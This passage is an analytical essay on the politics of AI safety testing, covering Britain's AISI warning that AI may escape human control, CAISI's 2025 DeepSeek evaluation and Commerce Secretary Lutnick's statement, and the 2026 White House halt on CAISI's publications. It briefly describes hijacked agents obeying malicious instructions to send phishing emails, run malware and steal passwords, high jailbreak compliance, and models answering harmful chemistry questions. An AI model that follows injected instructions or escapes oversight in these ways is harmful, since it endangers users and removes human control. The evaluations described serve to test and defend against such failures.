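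The disagreement most likely to make the letter's scientific judgement look political is between the British and American governments, rather than between British parties. President Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and the Associated Press contrasted Burnham's warning with that position. Burnham tried to narrow the gap by telling MPs that he was looking for guardrails, "to use President Trump's phrase". But a British body's opinion that AI may escape control is inconvenient to an administration that opposes international limits, and AISI depends on the leading developers, which are American, for access to models.

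Some of those developers were giving similar warnings. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that on the day Burnham spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the American government to have the power to halt the development of a dangerous model. He also wanted Congress to stop developers from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days. Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Both companies' leaders went further than the passages Burnham had quoted from AISI's letter by proposing measures.

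Their agreement makes AISI look less like an outlier, but it isn't independent confirmation, because AISI relied partly on data from the same two companies and can't check all of it. Anthropic had gone public only two weeks earlier, and some people suspect AI companies of exaggerating the power of their products to attract investors. Anyone who believes that will also discount AISI's warning, to the extent that it relies on what the companies report about themselves. AISI's own test results are the best answer to this suspicion. For instance, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone once doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 was doubling in under five.

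The political criticism fell on Burnham. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collected comments from several publications in the days after the hearing, and none of them accused AISI of partisanship. Tom Ough of the website UnHerd thought the letter and the attack on the benefits department had together changed Burnham's mind, and that taking so long reflected badly on him. Andrew McDonald of Politico wrote that Downing Street felt it needed to show that it had the issue under control. ITPro quoted Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, who wanted the government to go further and make transparency a condition of operating in Britain.

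In front of MPs from several parties, Burnham had credited Sunak with founding AISI, which made it harder to treat the matter as partisan. The reception may also have been mild partly because his principles didn't yet oblige a company to do anything, and no British party was campaigning against human control of AI. Opponents will have more reason to question AISI's motives when a government uses the institute's judgement to delay a popular product or justify a law that a rival party has promised to repeal.

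## The American evaluation of DeepSeek and the Commerce Secretary's statement, 2025

The letter from AISI's directors and Burnham's letter to MPs appeared as separate documents, so readers could compare them. Fourteen months earlier, the American institute had announced its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in a news release that also included the Commerce Secretary's opinion of the results. Most of the tests were ordinary evaluations, but many people first heard of them as evidence for the Secretary's claim that "American AI dominates", and some critics rejected both the tests and the claim.

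### A new name and a new purpose

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The old institute had issued only voluntary guidelines and had no power to limit anyone. The department's headline called the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", implying that the old one was neither. The announcement that gave CAISI its mandate therefore also contained a partisan statement.

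Lutnick added that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". These two jobs conflict whenever an American product does badly in a test.

The list of tasks below his quotation was more technical. CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in the adversaries' systems. The department did not ask it to look for political influence in American models. The word "adversary" was in the center's instructions almost four months before it published anything about DeepSeek.

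In July, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models, look for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish its evaluations. The White House had therefore chosen the country and one of the questions, though CAISI's staff chose how to test DeepSeek.

### What CAISI tested

CAISI published its results on 30 September 2025. It had tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule). Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that the testers ran DeepSeek's downloadable weights themselves. The results therefore cover the models but not how the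 company's servers in China handle users' data.

Most of the figures below come from NIST's news release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper American model, and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives the number of political questions.

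| Subject | What CAISI measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Share of tasks solved | The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks |
| Cost | Expense of reaching a similar level on 13 benchmarks | GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less on average than the best DeepSeek model |
| Hijacking | How often an AI agent obeyed malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to obey than agents using American frontier models |
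| Jailbreaking | Responses to overtly malicious requests, with a common trick for getting round safeguards | R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent, the American reference models to 8 per cent |
| Chinese government narratives | Answers to 190 open-ended questions on politically sensitive subjects | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives |
| Adoption | Downloads from model-sharing sites | DeepSeek's downloads had risen nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025 |

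The jailbreaking result is the most informative, because NIST gave both rates and they are far apart. For hijacking it gave only a ratio, and "12 times more likely" could mean a rise from 1 per cent to 12 or from 5 per cent to 60. It did, however, describe concrete consequences in CAISI's simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

The rates behind the ratio for political narratives are low. Ticong puts DeepSeek's rate at 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's rate is therefore roughly four times theirs in Chinese but nearer twice in English, the language in which most American customers would use the model. The growth in downloads is also hard to interpret, because R1 came out in January 2025 and almost any successful product grows enormously from its launch month.

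"Dominates" fits only some of the performance scores. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published that December about another Chinese model, lists results on eight benchmarks for most of the same models. GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight, but its lead varied widely. It scored 73.5 per cent to V3.1's 40 on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and led by less than one point on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only American model in the group with downloadable weights, on six of the eight, losing only the two cyber tests. GPT-5 is the relevant comparison for a government asking which country has the best model, but for a company that wanted to run a model on its own machines, the relevant American alternative was gpt-oss.

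### The report, the release and the quotation

CAISI published its methods and results in a technical report. NIST summarised them in a news release, which included five sentences from Lutnick.

The technical report consisted mainly of measured results, but it also contained a judgement about risk. NIST attributes to the evaluation the view that DeepSeek's security weaknesses and censorship may endanger developers, consumers and national security. Calling a narrative "inaccurate and misleading" was also a judgement. Daily Security Review and the technology site iHLS relay the evaluators' caution about the limits of their findings.

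NIST's release left out that caution, and its press officers generalised some of the results. They wrote in one heading that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable American ones, but the sentence below it compared only one American model with one DeepSeek model. The release still read as a summary of tests, with measured results and a judgement of risk qualified by "may".

Lutnick's five sentences went much further. He opened by thanking "President Trump's AI Action Plan" for a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". This was partisan because it credited an administration with a scientific result. "American AI dominates" was a loose description of the measurements. He then called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", which is both a risk judgement and implicit advice about what to buy. That claim went well beyond the evidence, because "foreign" includes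 French and Canadian models and CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company. He ended by promising continued American leadership under his department.

A commerce secretary is entitled to promote American products, and the Hatch Act did not bar the statement because it had nothing to do with an election. The problem was that NIST, an agency people trust for accurate measurement, put the quotation in the second paragraph of its release, before naming the models or explaining the tests.

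Some of the press then confused the report with the statements made about it. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, said in a headline that the CAISI report found that American AI dominates. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the phrase "adversary AI" to the report. At Tom's Hardware, Morales correctly attributed Lutnick's words to him, but a reader commented below the article that he would be skeptical of such claims while the administration had "coercive control" of departments and their results. This is one anonymous comment, and experiments are better evidence of how far partisan statements reduce trust. But it does show how they could reduce it, because the reader doubted the data on account of who was presenting it.

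Lawmakers found the evaluation useful. Axios quoted a congressman who said it confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models and cited it in support of banning DeepSeek from government devices. He could have made that argument from the hijacking and jailbreaking results alone, since keeping a model that follows malicious instructions off government devices is a fairly modest response. Lutnick's praise for the President added nothing to the case for the ban.

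### Which criticisms would remain without Lutnick?

The most detailed attack was Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford makes open models, including some with their safeguards deliberately removed, so unlike CAISI, he doesn't regard a model's refusals as a virtue. He called the evaluation a political hit piece and cited the Secretary's statement as proof that it was industrial policy. If NIST had deleted the quotation before publishing, some of his objections would no longer have applied, but several would have been just as strong.

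His complaint about secret benchmarks would remain. Outsiders can't rerun a test they can't see, or check whether its tasks happen to favour one developer. CAISI has a good reason to keep tests secret, because developers may train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and so inflate its score. But the performance finding doesn't depend on secret tests, because the gap also appears on public ones such as Cybench. CAISI could let another government's institute repeat a sample of the private tests. It has run joint tests with AISI before.

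Hartford also objected to the choice of models, but he was partly mistaken. He wrote that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, although gpt-oss was among the four American ones. Still, one open model isn't enough to show whether poor security is a weakness of DeepSeek, of Chinese developers or of open models in general. Hartford says gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak, and NIST's release gives no separate figure for it. Testing Meta's Llama or models from the French company Mistral would have helped settle the question. His demand for tests of American models from 2020 is weaker, since nobody choosing a model in 2025 was considering those.

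He was right that the evaluation had found no backdoors or spyware, and that someone who runs the weights on their own computer sends nothing to China. But he was wrong to conclude from this that the model had no security problem. An agent running on a laptop can still follow instructions in a malicious email and send the owner's passwords to a criminal. CAISI ran the weights itself and found this kind of weakness. Still, the word "dangerous" in a government statement about Chinese software will make most people think of spying, and that is a fair complaint against Lutnick more than against the testers.

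The objection about political narratives is the strongest of those that don't depend on the quotation. Someone has to decide which statements count as Chinese government narratives and which of those are inaccurate. This is easy when a model denies a well-documented massacre, but much harder when it describes the status of Taiwan. Winsome Marketing complained on its blog that readers couldn't tell which narratives CAISI had tested or how it had judged accuracy. NIST's Kimi page refers readers to a section on method in the technical report, so CAISI did explain its procedure, but not in the news release.

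Hartford also asked why CAISI hadn't tested American models for American bias. It hadn't because its instructions mention only foreign influence. It did test American models on the Chinese narratives, and they repeated few of them. However, Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. If the language of the training text causes part of the pro-Beijing slant, the Chinese government's demands on Chinese companies aren't the only cause.

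Without Lutnick's statement, the nationalist framing would be weaker but still present. NIST's own paragraphs list "adversary AI systems" among CAISI's duties, and almost every finding compares "U.S." models with those of DeepSeek or "PRC" developers. CAISI could have grouped the same data differently. AISI's later report on DeepSeek V4-Pro's cyber skills compared open models with closed ones, which is more useful to a security team that needs to know what attackers can download.

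### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's next evaluations were plainer. In the Kimi report, it stopped counting "inaccurate and misleading" narratives and used a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. This is an improvement because testers can record whether a model repeats a talking point without judging whether the point is false. Kimi agreed with about 26 per cent of the points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. NIST warned against comparing these scores with the September ones because it had expanded the set of questions. It still labelled the scores "censorship", although repeating a government's view is different from refusing to discuss the subject.

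NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on 1 May, quotes no politician and never uses the word "adversary". CAISI's main finding was that V4 Pro lagged behind the frontier by about eight months. It also called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested. V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. NIST put the cost finding in a heading, even though the Secretary of its parent department had recently publicised DeepSeek's weaknesses.

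The method was easier to inspect as well. CAISI stated that it had committed itself to its set of benchmarks in advance, which prevents testers from dropping the ones on which a rival does well. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure it had set the model up correctly. And it explained how it had combined nine benchmarks into one number, using a technique from the design of school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

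*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

Under this formula, the odds of success are e^(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), so the ratio between two models' odds depends only on the difference in their abilities and is the same for every task. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that each 200 points roughly triples the odds. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model tested, scored 1,260. This 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times V4 Pro's, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI compared V4 Pro's score with those of earlier American models and found that it was about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

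Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, objected that three benchmarks produced most of the gap. CAISI's table supports this. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on a hacking test, a private programming test and a test of abstract reasoning, and by no more than 7 on the other six. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, and the hacking and reasoning tests were each the only one in their area, so these three benchmarks carried half the total weight. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from only part of the test.

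CAISI could reply that tests on which every good model scores above 90 per cent can't tell good models apart, so a real gap would show up mainly on the hard ones. That is a reasonable defence, though it doesn't justify the particular weights. Brand and Lambert point to another index, from the research group Epoch AI, that puts the gap at three to seven months. AISI's estimate for cyber tasks alone was four to seven months. Brand and Lambert also disagree with each other about how close open models are. Any measurement attracts such disputes about method, and the critics could conduct them using CAISI's published table, without discussing the Commerce Secretary's motives.

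The V4 Pro evaluation does not show that CAISI had solved the problem. CAISI ran no security or narrative tests on V4 Pro, so it avoided the subjects on which the 2025 release had been most heated. Leaving politicians out was also only a practice, which the next press office could reverse. In June 2026, the month the White House ordered the center to stop publishing, Senator Budd's office (2026) was still citing the V4 Pro evaluation in a letter about unsafe Chinese platforms.

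### A rule for keeping comment separate

Since the 1980s, the United States has had a written rule to keep the release of economic statistics apart from political comment on them. The rule grew out of a dispute under President Nixon. According to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, Nixon's Labor Secretary twice described employment figures in early 1971 more cheerfully than the Bureau of Labor Statistics had, and then cancelled the bureau's press briefings. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics says that Congress responded with monthly hearings on unemployment, and that the White House budget office issued the rule, Statistical Policy Directive No. 3.

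The current version is in the Office of Management and Budget's *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024), in force since 19 February 2024. It covers the principal federal economic indicators, of which there were then 35. Its main requirements are these:

- The statistical agency itself issues the figures. It must publish the dates and times of the coming year's releases in advance, and may change them only for special, unforeseen reasons, which it must explain.
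- The President receives the figures early, through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. Anyone else may see them only under strict conditions, and under an embargo of no more than 30 minutes.
- Executive branch employees must wait "at least thirty minutes" after the official release before they say anything about the figures in public. The only exception is for the agency's own staff whom its head has designated to give technical explanations.

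The delay used to be an hour. When the budget office proposed halving it in 2023, it received 12 comments, none of which supported the change. Statisticians had already argued in COPAFS's *Comments on Federal Register Notice FR Doc. 2019-07172 Filed 4-10-19* that faster media made the hour more important, because politicians could now reach the public without going through journalists. The budget office answered that markets absorb the figures within seconds and that most news stories appear well within 30 minutes. It agreed with its critics that some delay was essential.

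The directive doesn't apply to CAISI, whose evaluations aren't economic indicators. Under an equivalent rule, NIST would have published the DeepSeek results and methods on an announced date, with CAISI's scientists available to explain them. Lutnick could have issued the same five sentences later, on his department's own page and under his own name. A journalist quoting "American AI dominates" would have had to take it from a politician's statement, and would have been less likely to attribute it to the report.

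The details would need to change. An institute can't know in December when Chinese companies will release models the following year, so it would have to set an interval rather than a date. It might promise to publish within 45 days of a model's release, since CAISI took 36 days with Kimi. Thirty minutes would also be too short. A jobs report gives analysts a few numbers they have already tried to predict, but readers need hours to work through 19 unfamiliar benchmarks, so a full day would be more sensible. There should also be an exception for emergencies, because a minister must be able to warn hospitals at once about a model that criminals are already using against them.

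Even then, the rule would cover only who comments and when. It wouldn't have stopped the White House from telling CAISI to examine Chinese models for propaganda, or NIST from writing "Shortcomings and Risks" in its headline.

### The dismissal of the labor statistics commissioner

President Trump had exposed a bigger gap two months before the DeepSeek release. On the morning of 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on schedule that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. That afternoon Trump ordered the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, fired, claiming without evidence that the numbers were "rigged" to make him look bad.

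The revisions were unusually large, but the bureau routinely revises its estimates. It asks employers how many people are on their payrolls, and many answer late, so it publishes a first estimate and corrects it as more replies arrive. McEntarfer's staff had labeled the first estimates as preliminary and published routine corrections in the bureau's regular reports, as the directive requires. The commissioner doesn't personally produce the estimates. William Beach, a former commissioner appointed by Trump, called the dismissal groundless.

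Trump's dismissal of McEntarfer did not break Directive No. 3, because the bureau released the figures at the proper time and he waited longer than the required 30 minutes. The directive protects the figures on the morning they appear, but not the official responsible for the next month's figures. By law the commissioner serves four years "unless sooner removed", and the Senate had confirmed McEntarfer by 86 votes to 8, but Trump removed her within hours of the release. His first choice to replace her was E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the bureau, but the White House withdrew his nomination at the end of September.

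The dismissal can harm credibility even if every later figure is honest. If the bureau reports strong growth, people may wonder whether its staff were afraid to report anything else. Inadequate funding can also harm credibility, though more slowly. The American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) found that the federal statistical agencies had substantially fewer staff than in early 2025 and significant gaps in their leadership, and no rule about press statements can make up for that.

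Trump broke the timing rule in January 2026, when he posted a chart on a Thursday evening with figures from the jobs report due at 8:30 the next morning (Fortune, 2026). The White House called this inadvertent, according to NOTUS's *Trump's War on Labor Data Didn't Change the Economic Outlook*. Newsday quotes Trump's explanation: "When people give me things, I post them." Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, told the paper that early disclosure can in theory lead to fines or prison. Anyone could see that Trump had broken a rule by comparing his post with the published release time, but Lutnick's quotation in the DeepSeek release broke no rule.

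CAISI's leaders had weaker protection than McEntarfer. In 2025 no statute created the post of director, set its term or gave the Senate a role in filling it. A commerce secretary who disliked a result could replace the director or, as Lutnick had done in June, rewrite the center's task list. A rule about when the secretary may comment would not have prevented either.

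## The order to the American center to stop publishing, 2026

CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. In June, according to press reports, White House officials told it to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. Nobody had accused its staff of campaigning, so the episode is a good test of whether an institute can protect itself by sticking to measurement. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from anonymous press sources.

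### The removal of Collin Burns

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead CAISI, and dropped him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had started the job, who decided to drop him, and why.

The first account came from the conservative news site the Daily Signal. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org*, cited unnamed sources who said the department had picked someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding. A department official thanked him for his willingness to serve and gave no reason for the change. The site first wrote that Burns would leave CAISI, then corrected this. A day later, the Washington Post reported that he had been director and had resigned when asked to. According to the Post's account, as relayed by MeriTalk,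 the White House wanted him out once it realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer's July analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, also says the White House removed him, four days into his tenure, but attributes the decision only partly to hostility towards Anthropic.

The accounts may describe the same four days, since a new director spends the first week on onboarding. The disagreement about motive matters more. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", and the government had declared the company a supply-chain risk. If officials rejected Burns because of that dispute, they applied a political test to a technical post.

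Officials may have had a better reason, which is that the director had a conflict of interest. CAISI tests models from Anthropic and its competitors, and he had just left one of these companies. But his career was publicly known when the department chose him, and agencies usually handle such conflicts by keeping the person out of decisions about a former employer. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, stayed on as CAISI's head of AI safety, though he had left OpenAI years earlier. The department never publicly cited a conflict of interest, so the Post's explanation is more likely, but it depends on unnamed sources.

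The department gave the job to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. In May he announced the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and praised "independent, rigorous measurement science" in NIST's release. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the details of those agreements from its website later that month without explanation.

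### Executive Order 14409 and the halt

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release, reportedly reduced from 90 days in an earlier draft. The order also creates a second testing system. As Senator Ted Budd (2026) describes it, the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency must develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber abilities. They decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI's parent department isn't among the three bodies in Budd's account.

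A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. CAISI would continue to test models and share results inside government. The sources linked the directive to fears that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the directive, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda. Nobody has published the directive's text.

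Security may not have been the only motive. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, published later in June, describes a worsening dispute in which Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, and the Treasury Secretary's allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Officials competing to control a subject have reason to keep a third agency from publishing its own findings, even if every security concern they cite is genuine.

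Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, on 26 June. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible", to allow publication. His office's press release had a blunter headline, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lutnick, who was formally in charge of CAISI, received only a copy of the letter. According to CNA's later report *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary of a story in The Information, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross in about April to manage the center jointly with him, which may explain why Budd wrote to them instead.

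### What CAISI published afterwards

Publication resumed, at least in part, on 17 July, five and a half weeks after the Journal's story, when the agency released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI rated this Chinese model's general ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. It also found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did. Later in July, CAISI and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with a similar finding about cyberattacks.

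CAISI also contributed to work on methods. In late October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the center. In November NIST issued the center's draft guidance on measuring uplift. So the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* made too broad a claim when it stated on 8 November that the center had stopped publishing its research. But the two evaluations from July were of Chinese models and included American ones only for comparison. In 2024 the same center, under its first name, had published joint tests with AISI of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. No comparable report on an American model is known to have followed the June directive, and the administration has not announced that the directive is over.

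Fall resigned on 20 July, three days after the GLM-5.2 release. Mitchell reported the resignation in *SCOOP* (2026), citing two unnamed sources, and the Commerce Department confirmed it without giving a reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the center still had no permanent leader in November. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited press reports that the White House had "ousted" Fall as well as Burns. Neither Mitchell nor MeriTalk describes Fall's departure as an ouster.

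Khanna's main complaint was that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it was supposed to do so "as appropriate" under the President's AI Action Plan. The June directive can't fully explain this, because CAISI had already left the subject out of its 1 May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The main findings on GLM-5.2 don't cover it either. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI stopped running these tests or ran them and withheld the results.

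### The new name and the White House

The center changed its name because the President disliked the term "artificial intelligence". In late September Trump signed an order telling the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead. According to the order, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, the new words better capture the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". By 30 September NIST had retitled its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), and by 12 October Reuters was using the center's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order explains why the center dropped "AI" from its name, but not why the new name puts "Innovation" ahead of "Standards".

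TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that the order applies to documents other than statutes and, for now, defines the new term exactly as federal law defines artificial intelligence, so the center's subject stays the same. But researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. A careful scientist wouldn't apply the term to a model that fails half its tests, but the center's staff must now use it in the title of every report. This is a minor restriction on what they can say, and the order's stated justification is that it presents the technology more favourably.

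The Information reported in October that the White House planned to bring in three senior officials from the center, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared this would let officials alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the President might bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, since a President is more likely to fund a body he finds useful, and an independent body will sometimes be inconvenient.

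Cairncross, who reportedly helped to impose the halt, lost his job in November. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, gives no official reason but cites an unnamed person who said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took over temporarily, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Clayton comes from the intelligence services, which publish much less than NIST does. He also leads the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group with 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI.

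### The case for secrecy and the case for publishing

The security argument is strongest for a closed American model before its release. CAISI may have tested it with the safeguards removed, and attackers would learn from a detailed report which kinds of attack the model is good at and which tricks get past its defences. They might also learn what the government knows how to test for. Developers hand over these models voluntarily and could stop if they expected to read about the weaknesses in the press before they had fixed them.

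The argument is much weaker for models that anyone can download. A criminal who wants to know whether GLM-5.2 will write an exploit can ask it, so CAISI's report mostly informs people who are deciding whether to use the model. This could justify CAISI's publishing evaluations of Chinese open-weight models in July and none of closed American ones. But a government that wanted to publicise only its rival's weaknesses would publish the same reports. If CAISI explained which results it withholds, and for how long, readers could more easily tell which policy it is following.

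Budd based his case for publishing on American competitiveness. He argued that published findings help researchers and AI companies improve their work, and that businesses need to know which Chinese models are unsafe. He accepted that some threats justified secrecy and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. In the Associated Press story, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, argued on more democratic grounds that decisions about AI safety have "immense public consequence" and that officials should explain them in public. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety testing, in which the government crashes cars into walls and publishes the data.

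Publication also helps catch bad tests. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is correct will pass the agent, even if it made a serious mistake along the way. If the tester publishes the method, someone like Kapoor can point out the flaw. Otherwise, it could go unnoticed by the few agencies that see the results and influence decisions about which models are safe to release.

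Most of these benefits don't require publishing anything dangerous. Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give the maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair it before they announce it. CAISI could do the same for flaws in safeguards. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, shows another way to limit the risk. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale keeps the test data private so that developers can't train on it, but it announced results for about 30 advanced models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. Even when a model recognised that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered anyway. That is an important finding about safeguards, and Scale could publish it without revealing any dangerous chemistry.

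The Journal reported that the directive covered all of CAISI's public reports on models. The administration has never said which rules would replace it. A temporary pause while officials worked out such rules would have been reasonable.

### Advocacy, publication and leadership

"Muzzling" a scientific body can mean that the government has forbidden it to campaign, stopped it from publishing or replaced its leaders. These actions affect what an outsider can check in very different ways, but people sometimes use the word without saying which one they mean.

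A ban on advocacy leaves the evidence available. If CAISI could publish its tests but not call for a licensing law, readers could still examine the method, repeat the tests on an open model and argue for or against the law. The public would lose the experts' opinion but might trust their measurements more. Nobody imposed such a ban on CAISI in 2026, and its mandate requires it to argue abroad against burdensome regulation of American products.

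Because the ban stops CAISI from publishing its results, readers must rely on whoever else chooses to describe them, including the developers whose models it tests. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models because of their cyber abilities, and lifted them about two weeks later. Anthropic then announced that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The statement may well be accurate, but it came from the company that gained most from it. With CAISI's reports on hold, nobody outside could see what the researchers had tested, how often the safeguards had failed or whether the researchers had added any reservations.

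Control over who leads the center is the hardest restriction to detect. After Burns's removal, readers could still check every number in the GLM-5.2 assessment, but not which models a different director would have tested or whether staff had become reluctant to begin work that might annoy the White House. If the Post is right about his Anthropic past, other researchers also learned that they could lose a government job for having worked at the wrong company. CAISI recruits from a small pool of people, most of whom work for a few companies.

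The restrictions can also reinforce one another. An acting director who already runs all of NIST has less time to argue for publication, and a center that publishes little has fewer outside supporters to notice when its leader is forced out.

### Whether restraint protects an institute

CAISI's experience counts against the strong form of one argument for keeping AI institutes out of policy debates, that politicians will leave a body alone if it sticks to the science. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro quoted no politician and recommended no law, and the reported halt came less than six weeks later. Burns hadn't had time to publish or campaign for anything. The reasons that unnamed officials gave were his former employer in one case and the sensitivity of the findings in the other, and CAISI couldn't have avoided either problem by being more careful about what it said.

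CAISI had arguably never really stayed out of politics. Lutnick had used its first DeepSeek evaluation to promote his department, and its instructions favour American companies. Both served the administration that later ordered it to stop publishing, and if they protected CAISI at all, they did so for less than a year.

Restraint in advocacy can affect who comes to an institute's defence. It can't stop the institute's measurements from becoming politically important when they bear on a big decision, such as whether to let a company sell its best model. Budd, a Republican, wanted more reports on Chinese models, and Khanna, a Democrat, wanted to know why Fall and Burns had gone. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had called for a stronger center a week before the halt became public. Members of both parties have also worked on bills to write the center into law. The same coalition would probably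 not have defended a body that had spent the year campaigning for a pause in AI development. But the coalition couldn't get the June directive publicly withdrawn, and CAISI had no legal power to publish without permission.

Restraint also does little for an institute's influence. CAISI had kept to its technical role, and the officials with power were free to ignore it. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on the abilities of Anthropic's model during the export-control dispute, and that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. The magazine says these evaluations seem to have had little effect on the White House's decision, and attributes the outcome mainly to a struggle among the President's advisers.

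### What scientific integrity policies protect

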